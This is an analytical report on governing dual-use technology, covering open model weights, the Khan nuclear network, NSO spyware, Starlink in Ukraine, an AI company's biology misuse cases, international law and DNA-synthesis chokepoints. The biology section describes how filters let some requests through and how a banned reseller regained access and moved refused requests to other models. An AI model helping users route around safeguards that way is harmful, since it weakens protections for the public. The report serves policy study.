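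Defenders also benefit from open weights. A researcher who has the weights can examine how a model works inside, test it without the developer's permission and publish unfavourable results. A small organisation can use an open model to find flaws in its own software. However, attackers can use the same model, and they need only one flaw that the defenders have not yet repaired. Openness is therefore more likely to favour defence in much software, where repairs are quick and cheap, than in biology.

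Keeping models closed would not stop violent groups from using AI, since Boko Haram's units used commercial chatbots. The main security advantage of closed models is that a company can see such use and stop it, as Anthropic did when it banned the weapons engineers in Yemen.

Restricting open weights would also concentrate power. Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models. If they alone offered advanced AI, they could raise prices, refuse customers or shape what the public can learn, and a government could put pressure on all of them at once. Mozilla compares the danger to an earlier period when one company tried to control access to the web. These harms are more familiar than an AI-assisted pandemic and in some ways more likely, though much less severe.

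The gravest risks of openness come from the few open models that would be the first to give the public a highly dangerous capability. Restricting only those few would preserve most of the benefits of openness, which come from nearly all open models. Someone would still have to define the dangerous capability and test for it before release, and an overcautious or self-interested examiner could extend the restriction to harmless models.

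According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban could have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but the most capable open-weight model comes from Moonshot, which is based in China.

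## Firms that supply dual-use technology and firms that control access to it

A firm that keeps its product on its own computers, or sells only to chosen customers, has to keep deciding whom to serve, unlike a developer that publishes a model's weights.

A firm can supply dual-use technology, act as a gatekeeper to it, or do both. A supplier earns money by selling a capability, while a gatekeeper decides who may use it and can refuse or cut off users. A factory that makes machine parts is mainly a supplier, because it loses control of the parts once it ships them. An AI company that sells access to a model is both, because it earns money from each subscription and can end any of them at any time. The roles conflict because refusing a customer usually means losing a sale.

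### The Khan network

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the uranium enrichment industry in the Netherlands. The industry uses gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can make both reactor fuel and material for bombs. According to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), Khan had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced German centrifuge designs. From August 1975 Pakistan bought components from the industry's European suppliers, including Dutch companies that Khan knew.

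Khan later used this purchasing network to sell nuclear technology for profit, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a paper from RUSI, a British defence research institute. Iran received centrifuge drawings and samples in the late 1980s, and North Korea probably received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Libya ordered a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges. It also received uranium in gas form and a design for a nuclear weapon.

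Each centrifuge has roughly 100 different components, so Libya's order came to about a million parts, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. The Khan network spread the work across many companies. Malaysian police named alleged middlemen from Germany, Turkey, Britain and Switzerland. In South Africa, investigators found a huge system for running 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

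Many of the centrifuge parts came from Scomi Precision Engineering (Scope), a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff that also made car parts. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) said that B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan, had presented the order as oil and gas equipment. Tahir also provided a Swiss consultant, who took back each drawing when the staff finished a part, saying he was protecting trade secrets. Scope sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. On 4 October 2003, American and Italian authorities removed five containers of components from a ship bound for Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later.

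The police concluded that Scope's managers did not know what the parts were for. That finding warrants some caution because the prime minister's son controlled the company (The Washington Times, 2004) and the police relied heavily on what Tahir told them.

Controls aimed at buyers missed the network because the buyer on the paperwork was not the real one. An official who checked Scope's exports would have found a trading company in Dubai listed as the buyer. Scope's aluminium was also not on any control list, and Malaysian nuclear specialists who saw photographs of the seized parts could not say for certain that they were for a centrifuge. Someone would have had to see several companies' orders together to recognise the plan.

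The police believed that certain suppliers, mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, realised what the components could be used for. Governments had also missed chances to stop him. The Carnegie Endowment says American intelligence officials, who wanted to keep watching Khan, twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him.

Some of the equipment Khan sold was so poor that he had to replace it, and Libya barely unpacked much of what it bought. RUSI attributes this partly to Libya's lack of expertise and state capacity, the same kind of obstacle that held back Aum Shinrikyo. Iran, however, went on to develop at least four generations of centrifuge, though researchers dispute how much Khan contributed.

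### Commercial spyware

Unlike Scope, which apparently did not know its final customer, a spyware company that sells directly to governments knows who its customers are. Spyware secretly gives its operator access to the data on someone's phone. The Israeli company NSO Group makes the best-known product, Pegasus, and markets it as a tool against crime and terrorism, according to Al Jazeera's *USA* (2025). NSO says it sells only to government agencies, so it controls who can get the technology as well as supplying it.

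In May 2019 NSO, a private firm, used a flaw in the messaging service WhatsApp to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp sued in October. NSO replied that it had only followed its customers' directions and that it shared the legal immunity of the foreign states it worked for. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users* recounts that American courts rejected the immunity claim in 2020 and 2021.

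Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in December 2024 that NSO had broken federal and Californian laws against computer misuse, as well as WhatsApp's terms of service. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages in May 2025. That October, Hamilton capped the punitive damages at nine times the compensation, which left a total of about $4.4 million, or some $3,200 per device, with nothing for the people whose phones NSO had targeted.

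Hamilton also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users and ordered it to destroy any code that depended on the service. This injunction is a greater threat to NSO than the damages. NSO told the court that the injunction could threaten its existence, CyberScoop reported.

The injunction has proved hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that NSO had created 23 new accounts and sent malicious links. She refused on 16 October because WhatsApp would not reveal how it had traced the activity to NSO. She found only that WhatsApp had not proved a violation, not that NSO had obeyed the injunction. WhatsApp feared that revealing its methods would make spyware harder to fight, according to *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 to avoid a similar disclosure.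 A company can therefore be confident that someone is misusing its service but unable to prove it without disclosing methods that would help the culprit.

NSO has appealed against the ruling on liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). It was still filing arguments in August, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026). Journalists have had less success than WhatsApp. On 30 September 2026 a court dismissed a suit against NSO by members of El Faro, a Central American news organisation, who had been attacked with Pegasus. Their lawyers intend to appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

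### The Pall Mall Process

Lawsuits deal with one company at a time, but in 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process to agree standards for the whole trade in commercial hacking tools. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) asks governments to license exports only to a specific end user and for a defined lawful purpose. It also suggests that they consider excluding irresponsible vendors from public contracts and requiring vendors to know their customers. Khan's network shows that such rules work only if somebody checks that the named customer is the real one.

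The code is voluntary, and although about 100 countries have bought such tools, according to British intelligence, only 27 had signed it by July 2026. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, reports that Israel and India, where some of the vendors are based, do not take part. The legal scholar Fionnuala Ní Aoláin told him that the process encourages further use of spyware by treating it as normal. Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher, sees more value in the process because drafting the code made governments debate their own use of these tools for the first time. She doubts that they will agree to be held to account, since many consider the tools important to national security.

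Guidelines for companies, which followed on 11 November 2026, ask firms to vet customers, build in technical safeguards, watch for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. Of the 43 countries at the conference, 14 endorsed them, including the United States. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) notes that there are no penalties and that any pressure will have to come from governments as buyers and licensing authorities. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that campaigners had wanted mandatory "kill switches". A vendor with such a switch could control access to its tools even after selling them.

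Both documents rely on governments to punish vendors, but those governments may also be the vendors' customers. Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, argues instead for a binding and enforceable framework. This would replace voluntary promises, but states that want to keep buying spyware could still refuse to join.

### Starlink in Ukraine

The American company SpaceX can decide where its customers' Starlink terminals work. These small ground terminals provide internet access by satellite. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government asked SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, for the service, and terminals arrived within days. Ukraine's army soon relied on them for communications and for operating drones.

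In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. The drones used Starlink, which did not work near the Crimean coast. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to switch it on, he refused, and the attack failed. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off existing coverage, but later corrected this to say that coverage had not been active there. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He also said American sanctions prevented the company from providing service in Crimea without government approval.

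In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had intervened more directly during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in autumn 2022, ordering engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If it is true, the order is harder to defend than his refusal to extend coverage to Crimea, because soldiers plan around a service they already have.

Musk may have been right to fear that an attack on the fleet would widen the war, but governments normally make that judgement, and they can draw on intelligence that a company lacks. States have since become more involved in Starlink's use in the war. In June 2023 the US Defense Department said it had contracted with SpaceX to provide Starlink for Ukraine. In early 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX introduced a register of approved terminals to stop Russian troops from using the service.

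### Five biological research cases

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which covers the weapons engineers in Yemen, also describes five cases in which biological research done with Claude could have helped make medicines or weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

| Research | Possible benefit | Reason for concern |
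|---|---|---|
| How chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity | Vaccines and treatments | The work was due to take place at a military institute |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Earlier warning of a natural pandemic | It could create a more dangerous virus or cause a laboratory accident |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | Ways to weaken a virus | The same knowledge could help preserve or strengthen one |
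| Molecules from animal venom | Painkillers and antidepressants | Some of the molecules could lead to paralysing agents |
| Redesigned toxins | Mostly medical | The researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

Anthropic's automated filters worked best on the kinds of research they were built to catch. They blocked the chikungunya requests and confined the bird flu researcher to the company's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help. But they allowed Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, to draft an entire poxvirus grant application in about an hour, because the proposal was about weakening the virus. They also let most of the venom and toxin work through, since they screen mainly for help with known weapons.

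Better filters could not reveal what the researchers intended, and asking them might not help either, because they might not know what their work was for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

Anthropic closed the accounts without establishing what the research was for. It chose caution because missing a weapons project could have severe consequences, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said he did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya work into a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, went further than Anthropic's evidence when he described the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers".

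Anthropic said it banned the researchers in the venom and toxin cases because they were in places where it does not offer its service. It can enforce this location rule without judging anyone's science. But such a ban is not evidence that the research was dangerous, and a scientist in a permitted country could have done the same work without breaking the rule.

The bans also had limited effect. The chikungunya request had come through a platform that resold access to dozens of life scientists. Its operator regained access within days and later used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. As with the horsepox paper, one refusal was not enough to stop the chikungunya research.

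### Whether firms should have this authority

The argument for letting firms decide has two main premises. The first is that firms see misuse before anyone else. Anthropic learned of research plans that outsiders were unlikely to see, and WhatsApp noticed suspicious accounts on its own service. This premise is sound for firms that run a continuing service, though each sees only its own part of a project. It is much weaker for a firm like Scope, which sold an object and never saw how the buyer used it.

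The second premise is that firms can act fastest. Anthropic can close an account as soon as it finds a problem, whereas WhatsApp waited more than five years for a court to rule that NSO was liable, and the Pall Mall Process took nearly three years to produce voluntary guidelines for companies.

Together these premises justify letting a firm suspend a suspicious user at once, but not letting it make the final decision, because someone else can review the suspension afterwards. A later review is less useful in war, where a missed chance to attack may not return.

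The main objection to firms controlling access is that they do not answer to the people their decisions affect. Ukrainians could not remove Musk by voting, and they had no comparable satellite service to switch to. Firms must obey the law and honour their contracts, but a government that receives a service as a favour has few contractual rights to enforce. A purchase contract such as the Pentagon's partly meets this objection, at least for the government that signs it.

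Firms also have conflicts of interest when they decide who may use their technology. NSO earns less if it vets its customers strictly. In the report that describes the biological cases, Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese AI laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. It therefore closes accounts to protect its product as well as the public, and outsiders cannot easily check which motive mattered more in a given case.

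When a firm screens researchers for dangerous intent, most of its mistakes will affect honest scientists, because they far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose that 20 researchers in a hypothetical group of 2,000 intend harm. A review that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 18 dangerous researchers and 99 honest ones. If the firm closed every flagged account, about 85 per cent of the closed accounts would belong to honest researchers. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

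These errors might still be worth accepting if one of the 18 could cause a pandemic and the 99 lost only a useful tool. This assumes that the ban keeps the 18 out. Someone with a hidden purpose has more reason to return under a false name than an honest scientist, who may give up. If most of the 18 come back, the ban protects the public much less but still harms medical research.

### Firms, states or shared control

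Letting firms control access makes good use of their speed and technical knowledge, and keeps governments from deciding who may use a general-purpose tool. The main weakness is that nobody outside the firm is obliged to correct a wrong decision. A banned scientist may also find another supplier, whether the ban was a mistake or the scientist is dangerous.

Letting states decide who gets access would leave the decision to officials who, in some countries, answer to courts and voters. A state can also bind every firm in its territory, so a user whom one firm refuses cannot simply turn to another. The main weakness is that states misuse these technologies too. NSO says its customers are all governments, and a government that controlled access to AI could cut off its critics or favour its own weapons scientists.

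Governments and firms increasingly say they want to share control. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no government, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone. SIPRI's *Reducing risks by controlling possession and use of civil materials* similarly calls for public regulators and businesses to develop security standards for sensitive civilian goods together, without raising costs too much or taking extensive control away from civil society.

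For biology, both Weber and Anthropic favour giving powerful models only to trusted researchers. Anthropic would check users' identities and institutions and keep enough data to detect misuse. If the company alone chose whom to trust, access would still be under private control. A public body could set the criteria and hear appeals, while the company kept the power to suspend an account immediately. Independent examiners could also inspect a firm's detection methods in confidence, which might have helped WhatsApp. However, an accused user would find it hard to challenge evidence they could not see.

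Shared control is the most promising of these arrangements because it uses firms' knowledge without giving them the final decision. Its main weakness is that firms and governments can blame each other when something goes wrong. This problem is already visible in the Pall Mall guidelines, under which companies are supposed to police their customers and governments are supposed to police the companies, even though some of those governments are also customers.

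## What international law requires of states and what it leaves out

The Pall Mall guidelines are voluntary, but even binding international law applies to private parties mainly through governments. The rules of state responsibility define when conduct legally counts as a state's own, as when a government orders an attack. States also have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable steps against serious harm that private parties under their jurisdiction might cause. A government that ignores a private group's preparations for an attack is responsible only for its own neglect.

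### When private conduct counts as a state's own

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules of state responsibility in a series of articles. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often cite them. A state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Officials' conduct in their official role is attributable to the state, even if they exceed their authority, but private people's conduct usually is not.

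Article 8 is the main exception. It treats private conduct as a state's own if the state instructed, directed or controlled the person or group in carrying it out. Supplying money and weapons is not enough by itself.

A state can breach its duty of due diligence even if it did not instruct or control whoever caused the harm. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned passing ships.

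In a later case, the two rules led to different results. The ICJ found in 2007 that the Bosnian Serb forces who committed genocide at Srebrenica had not acted under Serbia's instructions or control, so the genocide was not Serbia's own act. But Serbia had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent the crime, because it had influence over those forces and did not use it. The court awarded no compensation because nobody could show that an effort by Serbia would have succeeded.

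### A proxy, a disobedient firm and a country without a law

The leading case on armed proxies concerns the contras, rebels whom the United States supported in Nicaragua in the 1980s. The ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. In the Tadić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test, "overall control", which required the state to help plan and supervise military operations as well as pay for and equip the fighters. The International Law Commission plays down the conflict between the courts, because the tribunal was trying an individual and deciding which laws of war applied.

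Under either test, supplying drones to the Houthis would not by itself make Iran responsible for their attacks. Due diligence is easier to apply. The UN panel that reported on the Houthis' Iranian drones in 2018 did not have to prove control to find that Iran had breached an arms embargo by failing to take the steps needed to stop the supply. Yemen could also become responsible for the attacks, because Article 10 attributes an insurgent movement's conduct to the state if the movement becomes its new government.

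If a company defies its government by secretly selling a controlled product abroad, the sale is usually not the state's act, and the state is responsible only for poor supervision. But if the law has given the company a public function, such as running border checks, its conduct in that role counts as the state's even when it disobeys orders.

Abdul Qadeer Khan counts as a non-state actor under Resolution 1540 if he sold nuclear technology without his government's authority. But he also ran a government laboratory, and under the rules of state responsibility an official's unauthorised acts can still be attributed to the state. Pakistan could therefore be responsible for a sale that the resolution treats as the work of a non-state actor. His deals through brokers in Dubai look more like private business, and no international court has ruled on whether Pakistan was responsible for his sales.

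Where a country has no relevant law, a firm can cause harm without breaking any local rule. Its government cannot use the lack of a law as a defence, because whether a state acted wrongfully depends on international law, not domestic law. In the best-known precedent, a tribunal in 1941 held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned Canadian smelter that had damaged farmland in the United States. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and international courts generally cannot hear a case against a state without its consent.

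For newer technology, it is harder to say what a reasonable government should have known or done. States disagree even on whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. The Netherlands says it is, while Britain said in 2021 that states' practice had not yet established such a rule.

Another weakness is that, under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A government could leave a dangerous laboratory unregulated for years before a neighbour had a claim of this kind. If a treaty requires governments to pass laws, a state that fails to pass them can be in breach before anyone is hurt.

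### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere under its control. This covers companies and individuals as well as government laboratories. But the convention lets each member decide what measures are necessary. The United States ratified it in 1975 and did not make private possession of biological weapons a specific federal crime until 1990.

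Nobody checks whether members comply. The Soviet Union helped found the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose trade secrets. Members still hold review conferences, partly to consider new science, and IDSA (2022) reprints the final document of the December 2022 conference. The convention's small support unit advises governments but has no power to inspect anyone. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2022) reported taking part in 17 activities related to Resolution 1540 since 2016.

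### Why the chemical convention reaches industry

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires much more of its members. Under Article VII, they must make prohibited activities a crime for everyone on their territory, and for their own citizens abroad. Japan had no law against making sarin when Aum Shinrikyo made it, and passed one only in April 1995, a month after the attack on the Tokyo subway.

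The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so it automatically covers newly invented poisons. Three lists, called schedules, determine what industry must report, and they range from chemicals with almost no peaceful use to those that factories make in large quantities. A company tells its government what it produces, the government declares the plant to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and OPCW inspectors can visit to check the declaration. Member states must ensure that private owners let the inspectors in.

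The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only treaty on chemical or biological weapons that gives international officials regular access to private businesses. This access was possible partly because large-scale chemical production can be measured. Inspectors can compare tonnes of raw material with tonnes of product, whereas a biologist can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample and then destroy it. Companies also had reasons to cooperate, since the treaty protects confidential information. It also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, so exporters wanted their governments to join. The American chemical industry campaigned for ratification.

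Erath (2026) notes in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993 despite the ban. Governments, above all Syria's, were responsible for much of this killing. Routine inspections do little against a secret workshop, because inspectors visit plants that governments have declared. Members may request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none did so in the treaty's first quarter-century. Against groups like Aum, the criminal laws that members must pass are probably more useful than the inspections.

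Prosecutors can use those laws in very minor cases. They once used the US law against a woman who had spread chemicals on the door handle and car of her husband's lover, causing a minor burn. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime.

### Resolution 1540 and its record

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every state, including those that never joined the conventions. The UN Security Council imposed three main duties:

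1. States must not support non-state actors that try to develop, obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. They must pass and enforce "appropriate effective" laws that forbid non-state actors to make, possess, transfer or use these weapons.
3. They must control related materials, which includes keeping account of them, protecting them physically, and policing borders and exports.

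A state without such laws is in breach even if no one on its territory has tried to make a weapon. Malaysia, where Scope made centrifuge parts for Khan, passed a comprehensive export control law in 2010, six years after the resolution. The Council did not define "appropriate" or "effective". This lets a small country with no chemical industry adopt simpler rules than Germany, but it also makes a weak law hard to condemn.

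The resolution called on states to report what they had done. According to the United Nations, 185 states had sent a first report by March 2022 and eight had not. These reports describe a country's laws but do not show whether it enforces them. The committee that reads them cannot inspect or punish a country. In August 2025, its chair told the Council that full implementation "remains a long-term task", according to the United Nations.

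The committee's mandate runs until 30 November 2032, with a full review after five years and another before renewal (United Nations, 2022). Its unfilled posts suggest that governments do not treat it as urgent. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) noted in March that the committee still had no chair to give its annual briefing. UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, mentions vacancies in the committee's group of experts. It also describes the committee's first technical guide to export controls, which is voluntary.

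### The case for a governance gap

Many writers conclude that international law leaves a gap around private developers and violent groups. Their argument has four premises.

1. Treaties on dangerous technology bind states.
2. States must therefore bind firms and individuals through their own laws.
3. Many states do so weakly.
4. Knowledge and software can cross a border without a shipment.

If these claims are true, a dangerous capability can pass from one private party to another without anyone breaking a rule that a court will enforce.

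Treaties mainly bind states. International courts can try individuals for war crimes, but none can fine a company for selling carelessly. According to SIPRI, arms control covers military and dual-use items, so it leaves out purely civilian goods that someone could misuse, many of which are privately held. The record of Resolution 1540 suggests that national laws are often weak, but it does not reliably show how weak.

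The premise about knowledge and software matters most for AI. RUSI's *Intangible Technology Transfers and the Crime-Terror Nexus*, by the legal consultant Katja Samuel, examines intangible transfers between criminal and terrorist groups, such as a conversation between engineers or a weapon design sent by email. Samuel surveyed treaties on organised crime, 19 international agreements on terrorism and the relevant Security Council resolutions, and found that they hardly ever make such transfers a crime. A 2016 resolution only encourages states to control them "as appropriate".

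Countries usually extradite a suspect only if the act is a crime in both, so it may be impossible to extradite a person who sends a design from a country where doing so is not a crime. Samuel proposes a new binding resolution, additions to existing treaties and, as a weaker alternative, a code of practice.

The gap she describes is narrower than it first appears. Resolution 1540 already requires states to punish people who help make one of these weapons, including anyone who knowingly emails a design to a terrorist. European export rules also treat sending controlled technology electronically as an export. The larger difficulty is publication, where the sender has no particular recipient in mind. European and American export rules generally exempt information that is already public. The exemption is sensible, because a law broad enough to cover every risky publication would also cover textbooks.

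Suppose a developer in one country publishes a model's weights on a server in a second, a user downloads them in a third, and a group uses that copy to plan an attack in a fourth. The developer's government may have no law about publication. The server's operator stores millions of files, and customs officers in the user's country have nothing to search. Only the government of the country under attack clearly has both a criminal law and a reason to enforce it, and it may have no power over anyone in the other three. Resolution 1540 would not resolve this either, because its export controls apply only to technology that a treaty, an international arrangement or a national list covers, and these may not cover an AI model.

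### How much private programmes have depended on states

Defenders of the existing system can reply that nearly every serious programme depended on a state's help, a state's failure, or territory that a hostile or weak state did not police. If so, rules that bind states already address most of the threat. The programmes described earlier strongly, though not completely, support this argument.

| Programme | What states did or failed to do | Help, territory or failure |
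|---|---|---|
| Khan's supply network | Pakistan employed him in a state laboratory, and other governments missed his suppliers | Help and failure |
| Houthi drones | Iran supplied them or failed to stop the supply | Help or failure |
| Al-Qaeda's anthrax projects | The Taliban gave the group sanctuary | Territory |
| Islamic State's mustard gas | Iraq and Syria lost control of cities and laboratories | Territory |
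| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin | Japan had no law against making it | Failure |
| Anthrax letters of 2001 | An American government laboratory employed the man the FBI blamed | Failure |

However, "failure" is a very broad category. Better policing could have stopped almost any attack, so if every missed chance counts as a failure, almost no attack can be a counterexample. Without that category, the reply does not cover Aum's attacks or the anthrax letters, which killed people with unconventional weapons and had no foreign sponsor. Closer domestic regulation might have prevented these attacks, but a ban on sponsoring terrorists would not have.

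Rules also work only on governments that care about them or fear the consequences of breaking them. The Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999 and demanded that they hand over bin Laden, but they refused. Even a willing government may lack the means to control an armed group, as Iraq did in 2014 when it could not keep Islamic State out of Mosul.

### Whether this still holds for AI and biotechnology

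International rules that bind states could be unusually effective for the most advanced AI, because most frontier developers are based in just two countries, the United States and China. But no treaty obliges either government to regulate what its AI companies develop or release.

An armed group may need less help from a state once a model is widely available. Boko Haram obtained its chatbots through ordinary subscriptions, without a government sponsor. Kempkey and colleagues point out that open-weight releases could bring much more capable systems to armed groups, though they do not forecast when. They also expect war to weaken institutions in the countries where it is fought, which is where such groups are most active. Governments there may therefore become less able to interfere just as the groups become less dependent on state support. Boko Haram still depended on territory and used AI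 for conventional attacks, so its case does not show that a group could build a weapon of mass destruction this way.

Biological work is still easier for a government to regulate than software, because it requires a physical place and physical materials. Whether the government notices the work depends on its rules. American oversight of risky research, for example, did not cover the horsepox project.

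Legal responsibility also requires evidence of who did what, because a victim must know which country an attack came from before it can accuse that country of neglect. In the preface to Harris's volume, the physicist Robert Rosner writes that investigators can sometimes trace nuclear material to its origin, but that this is far harder in biology and may be practically impossible for information technology. He also finds general agreement among governments on restricting nuclear technology, but none on restricting the other two.

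Binding states is still the most useful thing international law can do, since only states have police forces and criminal courts. But the argument that non-state actors would need a state's help is less reassuring for AI and biotechnology than it was for nuclear weapons. More will depend on whether well-meaning governments regulate competently, and their duty to do so is the vaguest part of the law.

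### AI and terrorism at the United Nations in 2026

UN bodies discussed AI and terrorism throughout 2026 without creating any binding duty. The subject had already reached the Security Council as part of a wider debate. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the Council and the General Assembly heard calls for more international scrutiny of AI in September 2025. That December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*).

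UN officials then warned the Council in February and August that Islamic State and its affiliates were using AI and drones. A speaker at the UN in August called for stronger oversight and for cooperation with the private sector. Secretary-General António Guterres had made a similar point in June, but added that technology also helps governments detect threats and that heavy-handed measures can drive people towards violence (Xinhua's *UN chief stresses prevention, cooperation in global counter-terrorism efforts* (2026)).

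The best chance to agree on something more specific was the review of the UN's Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy. Since 2006 the General Assembly had adopted every review by consensus, but on 1 July 2026 it had to vote, and three states voted against. ICCT's *A House Divided*, by the legal scholar Ben Saul, explains that some delegations wanted to add AI and other new technologies, while many others wanted stronger protection for human rights. They could agree only to renew the 2023 text with technical changes. In *What's Next After U.N. Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform*, Kimari, Alexion and Homstad (2026) complain that this again left human rights protections weak. Negotiators are due to try again in 2029, and AI models will have changed several times by then.

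On 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States, the Security Council issued a presidential statement. Such statements need every member's agreement but create no legal duties. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that the statement expressed concern about terrorists' use of new technologies, the internet and drones, and asked states to cooperate against it. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks beforehand over the wording on technology.

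The next scheduled opportunity to strengthen the rules is the 2027 review of Resolution 1540. At a 2026 meeting, Britain called for the review to produce clear recommendations for strengthening the resolution (UK government (2026), in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*). Latvia's ambassador told the same meeting that proliferation risks had become "increasingly diffuse" (Pavļuta-Deslandes (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, PR of Latvia to the United Nations*). But the resolution concerns only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, so even a much stronger version would not cover a group that asks a chatbot how to improve an ordinary bomb.

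## Controls on what a small group would have to buy

International law works through governments, which have to find a hidden group before they can punish it. Controls on goods work differently, because the group has to approach a supplier. A chokepoint is a good or service that a project needs and that few suppliers provide, so that access can be controlled. It works well under four conditions:

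1. The project cannot succeed without the item.
2. Few firms or governments sell it.
3. Sellers can tell dangerous buyers or orders from ordinary ones.
4. Substitutes are slow to appear.

Pipettes meet only the first condition. Almost every biology project needs them, but too many shops sell them to too many schools and hospitals for controls to have any effect. The table shows how the conditions apply to four cases where controls are more promising.

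| Item | Needed? | Few sellers? | Can sellers tell buyers apart? | Are substitutes slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, for any nuclear bomb | Yes, mostly governments | Yes, since few private buyers have any reason to want it | Yes |
| Synthetic DNA | For most engineered pathogens, but not for natural ones | About 200 sellers of gene-length DNA | Often, from the sequence and the customer | Partly, though desktop machines are improving |
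| Advanced AI chips | For training frontier models, but not for using them | Few makers, many resellers | Poorly | For training, yes |
| Rented computing power | Rarely, for a small group | A few large firms and many small ones | By name, but seldom by purpose | No |

Fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb, comes closest to an ideal chokepoint. The equipment for making it is harder to control, as Scope's centrifuge parts showed. *Trends in Technology Acquisition*, guidance from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, finds that Russian and Chinese state buyers often use front companies and make false statements about a product's use, but that their methods are less sophisticated than many people assume. An attentive seller therefore has some chance of noticing the deception. Such controls also weaken over time. In his preface to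 Harris's volume, Rosner observes that manufacturing tools once considered rare and precise become ordinary products, which no government can realistically regulate.

### Why DNA synthesis attracts so much attention

A DNA sequence on a computer has to be made into a molecule before anyone can use it, so Chan and colleagues describe synthesis as a critical control point between biological design and physical work. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the American think tank IFP, reports a comparison in which synthesis looked more promising than any of more than 200 other places to intervene. Engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic almost always requires synthetic DNA, and a seller can see from an order who the customer is and what they want. About a third of the sellers of gene-length DNA are in China, a quarter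 in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union, so rules in a few places could reach most of them.

DNA screening would not have prevented the biological attacks described earlier, because Aum Shinrikyo and the sender of the anthrax letters used natural bacteria. IFP knows of no case in which anyone built a weapon from synthetic DNA, and it accepts that controlling access to live pathogens is comparably important. Screening is therefore a precaution against a future danger, and it needs to be paired with separate controls on collections of dangerous organisms.

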